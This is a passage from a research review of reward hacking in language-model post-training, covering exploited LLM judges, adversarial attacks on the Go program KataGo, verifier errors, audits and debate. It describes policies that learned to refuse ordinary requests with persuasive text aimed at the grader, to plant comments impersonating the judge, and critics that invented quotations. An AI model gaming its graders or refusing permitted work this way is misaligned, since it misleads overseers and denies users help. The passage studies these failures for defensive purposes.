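*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the two brackets from the start of the report separately. The researchers had a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 answers to general requests from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on the gold judge's reasoning, wrote out their own reasoning first. The researchers kept the small judges fixed while training policies against them.

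In this set-up, the small judge's score is R̂ and the gold judge's score is H. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges mostly reached those judges' top score of 9, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, but later with larger ones. The researchers also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented it. The gold judge gave these outputs low scores, so they were recognized exploits, and fresh labels from the gold judge might have corrected them.

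The reasoning judges appeared to solve the problem. With judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text designed to persuade a grader that refusing was correct. All 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave such outputs high scores, even though its instructions were to look for manipulative text and score it very low. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, without success.

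The manipulation also worked on other judges. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares two answers, the policy scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar manipulation and scored even higher.

The reasoning judges did what a retraining loop is supposed to do, bringing R̂ close enough to H that the policy could no longer gain by exploiting the difference. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in H instead. More labels from the gold judge would not have corrected this, because the gold judge itself gave the exploiting outputs high scores. Most simulations of the loop treat the gold score as the truth, and by that standard the result would have looked excellent. However, the inspection covered mainly the Llama policies. The policies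 trained from Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, and their rising gold scores may or may not have had the same cause.

Average agreement with the gold judge could not have predicted these results. On held-out answers, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, at 88 against 86 on a 100-point scale. The results depended instead on access to the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only on the gold judge's scores, policies exploited them much as they had exploited the non-reasoning judges. A plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also picks up its mistakes, including its tendency to overrate well-argued refusals. The policy could then discover that flaw without training against the gold judge.

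### The judge or the gap

Researchers disagree about what determines how badly a policy will exploit its judge. According to the gap account, exploitation depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy. Wang attributes this view partly to Kenton and colleagues, who claim in their work on debate training that exploitation gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. According to the judge account, exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy, regardless of the policy.

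The difference matters for long training loops. If success depends on the gap between the labeler and the policy, a labeler that is good enough today will fail once the policy overtakes it. If it depends on the labeler's accuracy instead, developers can measure that in advance and have some confidence that the result will hold for stronger policies.

Wang's experiment weakly suggests that the judge itself matters more than the gap between judge and policy. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger gap in the judge's favor than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. If the gap were what mattered, the smaller policy should have taken at least as long to fool its judge, but it reached Wang's main threshold 3.5 times sooner. A second pair chosen in advance gave a result in the same direction.

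But the study can't separate the two accounts statistically, and the way it measures the gap makes clear why:

gap = log-odds of the judge's AUC − log-odds of the policy's accuracy

With only two policies, the second term has two possible values. The gap is therefore the judge's accuracy shifted by one of two constants, so for any one policy the judges' order is the same under both accounts. Depth correlated more strongly with accuracy (−0.69) than with the gap (−0.30), but the interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00.

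The bigger limitation is that 11 of the 12 judges were at least as large as their policies, so the study hardly tests the case that worries people, a judge weaker than its policy. The exception was a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, paired with the larger policy. It was barely weaker, solving 58.5% of the problems against the policy's 61%. It also came from another model family, and it could hardly have done worse than the judge Wang compared it with, which had been fooled almost completely. Wang found no sign of a gap effect in this pairing and doesn't claim that the result is conclusive.

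Mahmoud and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing the policy while keeping the grader the same. They trained Qwen policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against GPT-4o-mini. In all three runs, the undeserved share of new credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. That favors the judge account, though each size had only one run, and nobody measured whether the largest policy knew more medicine than GPT-4o-mini. The Llama policy that manipulated GPT-OSS-120B shows that a labeler far ahead of the policy can still be fooled, but it doesn't show that a labeler that has fallen behind would do no worse.

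Zhou's results fit either account. Each Qwen3 model judged itself, so the gap between policy and judge was about the same at every size. The final difference between pass rate and accuracy was also similar, from 64 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 53 at 14 billion. But the larger models weren't consistently stricter judges at the start, when false positive rates were 67% for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, so similar results would also be expected under the judge account.

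The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a judge's accuracy depends on whose answers it is judging. Four of Wang's judges graded both policies, and all four were less accurate on the larger policy's answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, had an AUC of 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.68 on the larger one's. If this continues as policies improve, a wider gap would cause harm by lowering the judge's accuracy, and accuracy measured on an older policy's answers would be too high an estimate for the current policy.

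To settle whether exploitation depends on the judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers or on the gap in ability between policy and judge, researchers would train many policies against one fixed judge and score them with an answer key. The policies would range from much weaker than the judge at the task to much stronger. If the judge's accuracy is what matters, all the policies should end with about the same false positive rate. If the gap matters, the rate should climb as the policies overtake the judge. A second set of runs would pair better judges with better policies to keep the gap constant. Exploitation should then fall if accuracy matters, and stay the same if the gap does.

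The comparison would have to use problems that every policy gets wrong at first, because stronger policies otherwise have fewer wrong answers that a judge could mistake for right ones. Wang made this comparison on 324 problems that both policies had missed in every starting sample. The larger policy was no better at fooling the judges, and it was worse against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Each pairing of policy and judge would also need more than a few seeds, because Zhou's Gemma runs varied so much. The experiment is feasible at small scale, since Wang's entire study took about 67 hours of computing on A100 chips. The most useful addition would be a 7-billion-parameter policy trained against a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, on problems hard enough that the policy still fails many of them.

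## Repeated patching of Go programs

Repeated patching can fail to remove every exploit even when all the labels are correct. Some judges fail as labelers because they approve wrong answers, but in the board game Go the rules determine who won, so every finished game has a correct label and H = R*. Researchers spent nine rounds finding attacks on a strong Go program and training it to resist them, and they could still train new attacks that beat it.

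### Training an adversary against KataGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned by playing against itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits per move.

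*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) showed that a program can beat KataGo without being good at Go. Amateurs can beat this program, called the adversary. It trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. As the adversary won more often, the researchers increased KataGo's search. After training with about 10% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, the adversary won 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million.

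The adversary gets KataGo to build a connected loop of stones around some of the adversary's own. It then surrounds the loop over a hundred or more moves and captures it, while KataGo does not detect the threat. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's creator David Wu suggested that programs like his have difficulty evaluating such groups, which are rare in normal play. A human can defeat this "cyclic" attack by capturing the stones inside the loop in time.

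### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, started from KataGo and the original adversary and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
2. Train the adversary further against the new defender.

The repairs worked well against known attacks. With 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on, and the final defender also beat the earlier adversaries. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which kept it from cycling between old weaknesses, as can happen when a training loop discards earlier data.

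Tseng and colleagues used the ninth attack as a test and did not repair the program after it. They also trained two adversaries without exposing them to the intermediate defenders. One leaves many of its stones in "atari", where the opponent could capture them on the next move. The other stalls by passing on its first few turns.

| New adversary | Final defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Further training, in GPU-days |
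|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 1,005 |
| Ninth in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 1,005 |
| Atari | 512 | 81% | 1,237 |
| Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 1,237 |
| Stalling | 512 | 91% | 211 |
| Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 211 |

The defense clearly helped, since the two separate adversaries almost always lost at 4,096 visits. But the ninth adversary shows that the final defender still has weaknesses when it uses very large amounts of search, and the other two might have found them with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor) before it abruptly found its winning strategy, so a stalled training run is weak evidence that the defender is safe.

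The patches also seem to have made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The unpatched KataGo beat the final defender in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

Across the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 needed to train the defender, so the bottleneck was finding new attacks rather than fixing known ones. A single attacker can need much less compute. The stalling adversary took only 211 GPU-days of further training, although it built on 2,223 GPU-days of training from the original adversary.

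Attacks probably required more compute as the rounds went on. The first took 238 GPU-days and reached defenders with 1,024 visits, while the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days and reached defenders with only 512. The comparison is rough because the researchers changed their rules for advancing and stopping along the way.

### Mostly the same attack

Every adversary in the series used a loop, as did the atari and stalling adversaries. The loops differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. A human who can beat one version can almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn them more or less one at a time.

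*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from FAR.AI, the research institute that led the study, describes several of the attacks as qualitatively new. The paper describes most of them as versions of the cyclic attack, which seems more accurate because the same human defense works against all of them.

The real exception came from attacks on the official KataGo, which Wu had been patching separately since December 2022 by starting about 0.1% of its practice games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against the December 2023 version and found a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and a new cyclic adversary won 65% at 4,096.

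Wu added positions from the gift and cyclic attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attack's win rate had dropped to 0% and the cyclic adversary's to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then used 293 GPU-days to train another cyclic adversary, which beat the May version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

That last adversary also beat older versions of KataGo, just as the ninth adversary in the other series beat every earlier defender. So the new weaknesses probably existed before the patches, but adversaries didn't need to exploit them while an easier attack still worked. Before these experiments, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that training could fix, or so many errors that someone could always find another. The results seem to fit the second possibility better, though most of the known errors involve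 a single concept.

### Later Go programs

These results are more than two years old, and Go programs have changed since. One early suspicion was that convolutional networks can't follow a long loop because they process the board in small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a program on a transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. A cyclic adversary trained against this program won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

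Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. In games started from 24 positions that already contained a loop, the original adversary won 24% against this network and 70% against a purely convolutional network of similar size. Both networks had learned from the same human games, so the improvement didn't come from patching. But the researchers tested only the existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues had already found that resisting a fixed adversary is easier than resisting a newly trained one.

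The KataGo project released transformer networks in 2026. According to AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, they misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of them against a newly trained adversary.

### How far the comparison goes

The defender's network estimates who is winning, much as a reward model estimates what a labeler will approve. The adversary corresponds to the policy because it steers toward positions where the estimate is wrong. The game result takes the place of the labeler, and each repair uses on-policy samples to retrain the network. Some exploitation remained after several rounds even though the labels were correct, as in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues.

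The biggest difference is that Go developers keep the defender, which must then face any opponent, while RLHF developers keep the policy. Once RLHF training ends, it no longer matters whether some other policy could have fooled the reward model.

Training also pushes the adversary harder to find mistakes, because it plays too badly to win much without them. A language model policy can also earn reward by writing better answers, and a KL penalty limits how far it moves from its starting model in search of exploits. In this respect, the Go results make patching look harder than it would be for a language model.

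Go programs are easier to defend than reward models in two respects. A computer can score a finished Go game with very little computation, so the defender gets as many correct labels as it can use. A reward model trained on human judgments gets far fewer, and it usually can't search further when an output looks suspicious, the way KataGo can in a difficult position.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

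Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that when programmers penalize an AI system's plan, the best remaining plan is often one changed just enough to escape the penalty. This anticipates much of what happened in Go. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of a system built to maximize human happiness. The system plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It then switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that the penalties don't cover, and later to paying humans to administer heroin.

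A system attempts a bad plan because the plan scores well, and a slightly different plan will probably score almost as well. Yudkowsky expects this problem when the system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain is too complicated for anyone to describe every similar plan, and the developers can't specify exactly what they value.

The third condition doesn't hold in Go. Arbital gives chess as a game where endless patching is unnecessary, because the program has an exact definition of winning. KataGo has one too, but the researchers were still patching it when their computing budget ran out. The definition covers only finished games, and in the middle of a game KataGo relies on a learned estimate of who will win. Yudkowsky allows for something like this with an early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board, and KataGo plays looped groups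 about as badly as that program plays its queen. If the programmers forbid the chess program from throwing its queen onto the right edge, it may throw it onto the left edge instead.

So the problem seems somewhat broader than his third condition implies. An exact definition of success won't end the patching if the system has to learn to predict success and generalizes poorly from each correction.

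Patching did finish when the researchers could define the whole class of bad behavior. During training, the gift adversary learned to drag out games until they reached the move limit. The researchers first scored those games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to 22%, and then as worse than any ordinary loss, which cut it to zero. The penalty covered every game that reached the limit, so no similar trick could get around it. Positions with a looped group in danger are much harder to define.

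In a comment on Yudkowsky's argument, Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would build a system that maximizes an objective minus a list of forbidden solutions, because that approach looked doomed. The retraining loop is a better design, because a reward model can generalize from a rejected output to similar ones. The Go defenders could also have generalized from their many correct examples, but they did so much less than an amateur would.

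### Whether a reward model has to be robust

Adam Gleave, who co-advised the Go project, has argued that weaknesses like KataGo's should worry people who rely on reward models. He accepts that RLHF works well today, but suspects this is partly because it mostly brings out abilities the model already has, which takes little optimization. Training a model to do a task far better than people would take much more optimization, and he doubts developers could collect human labels quickly enough to correct the reward model before the policy exploits it. He is also unsure whether later corrections would remove bad behavior that training had rewarded for a while, or teach the policy to hide it.

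The main reply is that each batch of labels only has to make it safe to optimize the policy a little further, until the next batch arrives. Exploits can remain as long as finding them takes more optimization than the policy gets between batches. Defenders of this view also expect the remaining exploits to produce poor answers rather than dangerous ones, and expect companies to fix them for commercial reasons. Gleave agrees that the reward model only needs to be reliable near the current policy, but thinks today's reward models aren't reliable enough even there.

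The Go results support the reply. The repairs made attacks take more compute, and at 4,096 visits they nearly stopped the two adversaries trained outside the series. An ordinary RLHF run with a KL penalty also applies much less optimization to finding mistakes than training an adversary does. But at lower search, an adversary needed only 211 GPU-days of further training to win 91% of games. The reply is therefore most convincing for short rounds with frequent labels, and Gleave's worry becomes more serious as developers train for longer between rounds of labeling. The experiment can't show whether a policy would learn to hide bad behavior, because the labels depended only on who won, which a policy can't hide.

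The Go results offer weak evidence that a policy may find new exploits more easily if it carries its old ones into the next round. The ninth adversary, which continued from eight earlier ones, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. The atari adversary, which started from a version that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack, won 4%. Part of the difference may be due to luck or total training, since the stalling adversary started from a skilled cyclic attacker and won only 5%.

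Gleave has proposed a procedure that would remove this head start. Developers would train the policy, collect human feedback on its outputs, and use that feedback to correct the reward model. They would then return the policy to its previous checkpoint and train it again with the corrected reward model, moving on only when people approved of the result. He expects this to need many more samples than ordinary RLHF, and suggests that the number of extra samples would be a useful measure of how much reward-model weaknesses matter.

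## Giving the labeler more information through audits and debate

Gleave's procedure moves on once people approve of the policy's outputs, so an exploit that people miss would pass every checkpoint. To remove it, developers need a different verdict, so they must give the labeler new information or bring in someone who already has it. They can audit a few outputs at greater cost, or have a second model criticize each output before the labeler decides. Either method may make the exploit recognizable, or the policy may just learn to mislead the auditor or the second model as well.

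### When accepted errors spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic verifier accepts or rejects each output. Their verifier never rejects a correct output, but it accepts some wrong ones. Since the verifier acts as the labeler, these wrong outputs are unrecognized exploits.

Every accepted output earns the same reward, so one might expect training to make correct outputs and accepted errors more common in equal proportion. The closed form for the best policy under a KL penalty does keep their ratio fixed. Actual training proceeds in small steps, though, and the ratio can drift. Let q be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Let v_C be the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives a correct output, which points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. Define v_E in the same way for accepted errors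 and v_N for rejected outputs. Then q grows exactly when

(v_E − v_C) · (v_C − v_N) + q |v_E − v_C|² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the dot product "leakage". It is positive when changes that favor correct outputs over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, if accepted outputs are tidier than rejected ones, and accepted errors are the tidiest of all, then learning to be tidy favors the errors most. The remaining term is never negative. It grows with q because accepted errors make up a share q of the outputs that training reinforces, so errors that are already common tend to become more common.

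In one of the paper's small simulations, leakage started at −1 and |v_E − v_C|² at 4, so errors should initially become more common if they make up more than a quarter of accepted outputs. When errors started at 10% of accepted outputs, correctness rose throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

This qualifies the earlier point that an exploit stays rare if the labeler merely fails to penalize it. In the simplest kind of policy, with a separate adjustable number for each output, errors the labeler accepts become more frequent relative to correct outputs only if they are already more common. That is unlikely on easy tasks but quite possible on hard ones.

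### What the verifier's record cannot reveal

Suppose the verifier accepts answers X and Y to some prompt and rejects answer Z. Its verdicts are compatible with several different truths, including these:

| Answer | Verifier | Both right | Only X right | Only Y right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | accepts | right | right | wrong |
| Y | accepts | right | wrong | right |
| Z | rejects | wrong | wrong | wrong |

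Two training runs with the same random choices would leave identical records even if both answers were right in one run and only X were right in the other. Both runs start from the same policy, so they draw the same prompt and output. The verifier gives the same verdict, so they make the same update. The next step again starts from identical policies, and this continues until training ends. Every probability and gradient that developers could compute from the records would also be the same.

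An alarm that uses only this record therefore cannot reliably detect accepted errors. It must go off in both worlds or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm in the world without accepted errors or misses them in the other.

Knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong. The records are identical whether only X is right or only Y is right, so a deterministic method gives the same verdict on X in both cases and is wrong in one of them. A method that guesses at random has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two cases.

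A correction based on the record also cannot be guaranteed to make errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. It would have to make Y rarer but not X if only X is right, and X rarer but not Y if only Y is right. The record is the same in both cases, so the correction would be the same too and could not meet both requirements.

A KL penalty has the same limitation because it depends only on the policy and its starting point. It does limit the spread of accepted errors, since their probability can differ from its starting value by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence. At K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points. But once K reaches 2, the bound is 100 percentage points and rules nothing out, and the summarization policies of 2020 had KL divergences far above 2.

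These results rule out guarantees, but they don't rule out success. The proofs assume that accepted outputs could be right or wrong in any pattern, but someone who knows arithmetic can dismiss many of those patterns by reading the outputs. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can defeat their argument. The limits matter most for errors that nobody involved knows enough to rule out.

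### Relabeling by the same labeler

The paper assumes a fixed verifier, but the reward model in a retraining loop changes every round. The argument still applies if the labeler's verdict on each output stays the same. Each new reward model is computed from the outputs and the verdicts, so two runs with the same outputs and verdicts produce the same reward models, however many rounds they last. The argument also applies when labelers disagree at random, as long as each output has a fixed chance of approval.

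The argument fails when the labeler's verdict depends on new information about the truth, as when the traveler discovers at the airport that no ticket exists. A new labeler can also help, but only on outputs where the two labelers disagree. New information about the truth can shrink the labeler's error, H − R*, whereas more labels of the old kind shrink only the reward model's error in predicting the labeler, R̂ − H.

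### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit reveals whether an accepted output is truly correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to push the policy away from accepted errors as it trains. Simply lowering the probability of the audited errors can also suppress correct answers, because both depend on the same parameters. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows. With g for the gradient of the verifier's reward and h for the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, the policy moves in the direction

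g − λh⊥

where h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Accepted outputs are either correct or errors, so any probability that the correction takes from the errors goes to correct outputs. Accepted errors become rarer when

λ |h⊥|² > h · g

The correction has to push harder against errors than the reward pushes toward them. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy might produce and are always right. Partial coverage can also work if making the audited errors less likely also makes the others less likely.

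To test this, the researchers trained a Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a rule in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the 12-digit answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the correct last pair and at least one wrong digit before it, so copying the hint earned full reward. Training on a mixture of good and bad examples had already taught the policy to copy the hint sometimes.

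| Training | Audits per run | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted outputs audited | 293 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 72 | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Each run used 320 training outputs, and the results after training are averages over five seeds. When training used only the verifier's reward, wrong answers came to dominate the outputs even though they never received a higher reward than correct ones.

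The perpendicular adjustment mattered less than the audits. Without it, the correction ended with slightly higher accuracy, at 98.4% with full auditing and 96.1% with a quarter as much. The adjusted version learned faster, however, reaching 85% on a separate set of prompts after five of the 20 rounds, compared with 66% without the adjustment.

This exploit was easy to audit because errors made up 56% of accepted outputs from the start, most of them presumably copied hints, and the audits were always correct. In one simulation, where the researchers chose in advance which outputs to audit, errors remained common if the audits covered only a small share of outputs.

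### How many audits it takes

If an exploit makes up a share s of the outputs, n random audits all miss it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. In the worked example, the unrecognized exploit made up 2.8% of outputs after the first training, so 100 audits would miss it about 6% of the time. If it made up only 0.1%, 100 audits would miss it about 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,000 audits.

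Auditing only outputs that the labeler approves can be far more efficient than auditing a sample of all outputs. After the first training in the worked example, most outputs were exploits A, B and C, which the labeler rejects. The good answer made up 4.6% of all outputs and the unrecognized exploit 2.8%, so the exploit was 38% of approved outputs. Five audits of approved outputs would find it 91% of the time. This advantage nearly disappears when the policy mostly gives good answers. Under the starting policy, for example, the exploit was only about 1.1% of approved outputs.

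After finding an exploit, developers may still have to audit many instances of it before the reward model stops preferring it. Suppose they audit a fraction ρ of the exploit's appearances, replacing the labeler's score of 0.9 with the true 0.1 in each. If the reward model learns the average, it scores the exploit at 0.9 − 0.8ρ. The developers would have to audit more than a quarter of the appearances to bring that score below the good answer's 0.7.

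Moya and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each audited error 1/ρ times, which makes the correction the right size on average. This adds noise, since at ρ = 1% one audited error counts as a hundred. It may be more efficient to tell the labeler what the audit found. If the labeler can then spot the exploit unaided, ordinary relabeling can correct the remaining cases after a single audit.

An audit can solve the problem or move it to the auditor, depending on what the auditor can check. An auditor can confirm that a ticket exists by looking up the reservation. In the study by Wen and colleagues, running the full set of tests would have exposed many programs that fooled people. A clinician who reads a counseling transcript knows more than most labelers but can still be wrong. If the labeler and the clinician both approve an error, their record looks the same as it would for a correct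 output.

Using audits in training also rewards the policy for exploiting the auditor. Errors that the auditor catches become rarer, and those it misses can become more common, as happened with relabeling in the worked example. Developers can avoid some of this pressure by using some audits only for measurement and keeping their results out of the reward.

### Critiques written by a model

A model can criticize every output, whereas most audits would be too expensive to run on all of them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at this by OpenAI: CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find mistakes in code. To get examples with known mistakes, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written programs and record what they had done. The contractors then ranked critiques of those programs, and the researchers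 used the rankings to train a reward model for the critic.

CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who came from the same pool of contractors that labeled ChatGPT's training data. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

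The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic claimed to have found a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Still, the result is direct evidence that a critique can lead a reviewer to reject an answer that a labeler had approved.

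Some of those new rejections may have been wrong, because CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. People working with it invented fewer bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. Critiques that made more claims included more real bugs but also more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training.

They never trained a policy on labels made with the critic's help. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. If a critic regularly overlooks one kind of bug and labelers come to rely on the critic, that kind of bug could become harder to catch than it was without the critic.

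*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critique helps a judge. Stronger models wrote and criticized solutions to coding and logic problems, and weaker judges evaluated them. In three of five pairings of model and judge, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little change in how often it rejected right ones.

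The critic made no measurable difference in the other two pairings. In those, it was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's claims instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's claims. This is plausible, but five pairings can't establish it, and the three that benefited also had the most capable models. The researchers also didn't train any policy against these judges, so the results don't show whether the benefit would last under that training.

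### Debate as a training method

Training can make a policy better at fooling the judge, so a critic that trains alongside it may be able to keep up. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style math problems:

1. The policy writes a solution. In this role it is the solver.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a short critique of the solution.
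3. A fixed judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favor, r, and the critic's is 1 − r. Both rewards train the shared model.

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, though the paper gives no parameter counts. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the validation problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. The main baseline used the same judge without a critic, and another run rewarded correct answers directly.

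| Reward | Peak validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between the judge alone and the correct answers, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it counts several solutions to the same problem as independent.

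The results after the peak matter more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. With debate, both accuracy and the quality of the verdicts held up through many more training steps.

With the judge alone, the solver learned blatant exploits, adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its outputs contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. These tricks didn't appear in the debate runs, although the solver still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

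The critic may not account for all of the benefit. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the solver received less optimization per step. This slower training could delay exploitation even without a critic.

### Where debate failed

The critic gets the same reward for persuading the judge that a right answer is wrong as for exposing a real error. Debate therefore depends on true criticisms being more persuasive than false ones, and the evidence on this is mixed.

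In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training probably teaches the critic to exploit the judge by default. They also describe a concurrent experiment by another group in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

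Asking the critic to be honest helped only briefly. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it had learned to quibble over the wording of problems. Training on the reward also overrode the solver's instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it soon learned to solve the problems anyway.

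Debate was no better than the judge alone when the judge could declare a draw or when the critic didn't train along with the solver. In tests without a critic, asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster exploitation, and making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually made exploitation worse.

A separate experiment shows that a critic can recognize an error without being able to convince the judge of it. The researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. In debate, the reward depends on the judge's verdict, so an exploit that only the critic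 recognizes can still earn reward.

### Weaker judges

To test debate with a weaker judge, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited the judge faster, with or without a critic. This fits their claim that a judge weaker than the policy is exploited more. But the change both made the judge less accurate and widened its gap with the policy, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations Wang tried to test.

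The critic also behaved worse with the weaker judge, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge, but the replies relied on capital letters and accusations, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better arguments.

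The researchers expect debate to keep working better than updating the reward model as models improve, because debate uses the policy's own abilities to help the judge. This is an advantage over retraining if the labeler never gets new information. However, the researchers didn't compare debate with retraining, and a more capable critic may get better at inventing errors as well as finding them. Their judge could also check the critic's claims against the mathematics, while judges of open-ended answers often have much less to check against.

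Developers could audit some of the debates to find out whether the critic is leading the judge toward correct or incorrect verdicts. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's accuracy with an answer key. Without one, developers could check a random sample of 100 solutions that the judge accepted and estimate the share that are wrong to within about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal the kind of collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw without a critic.
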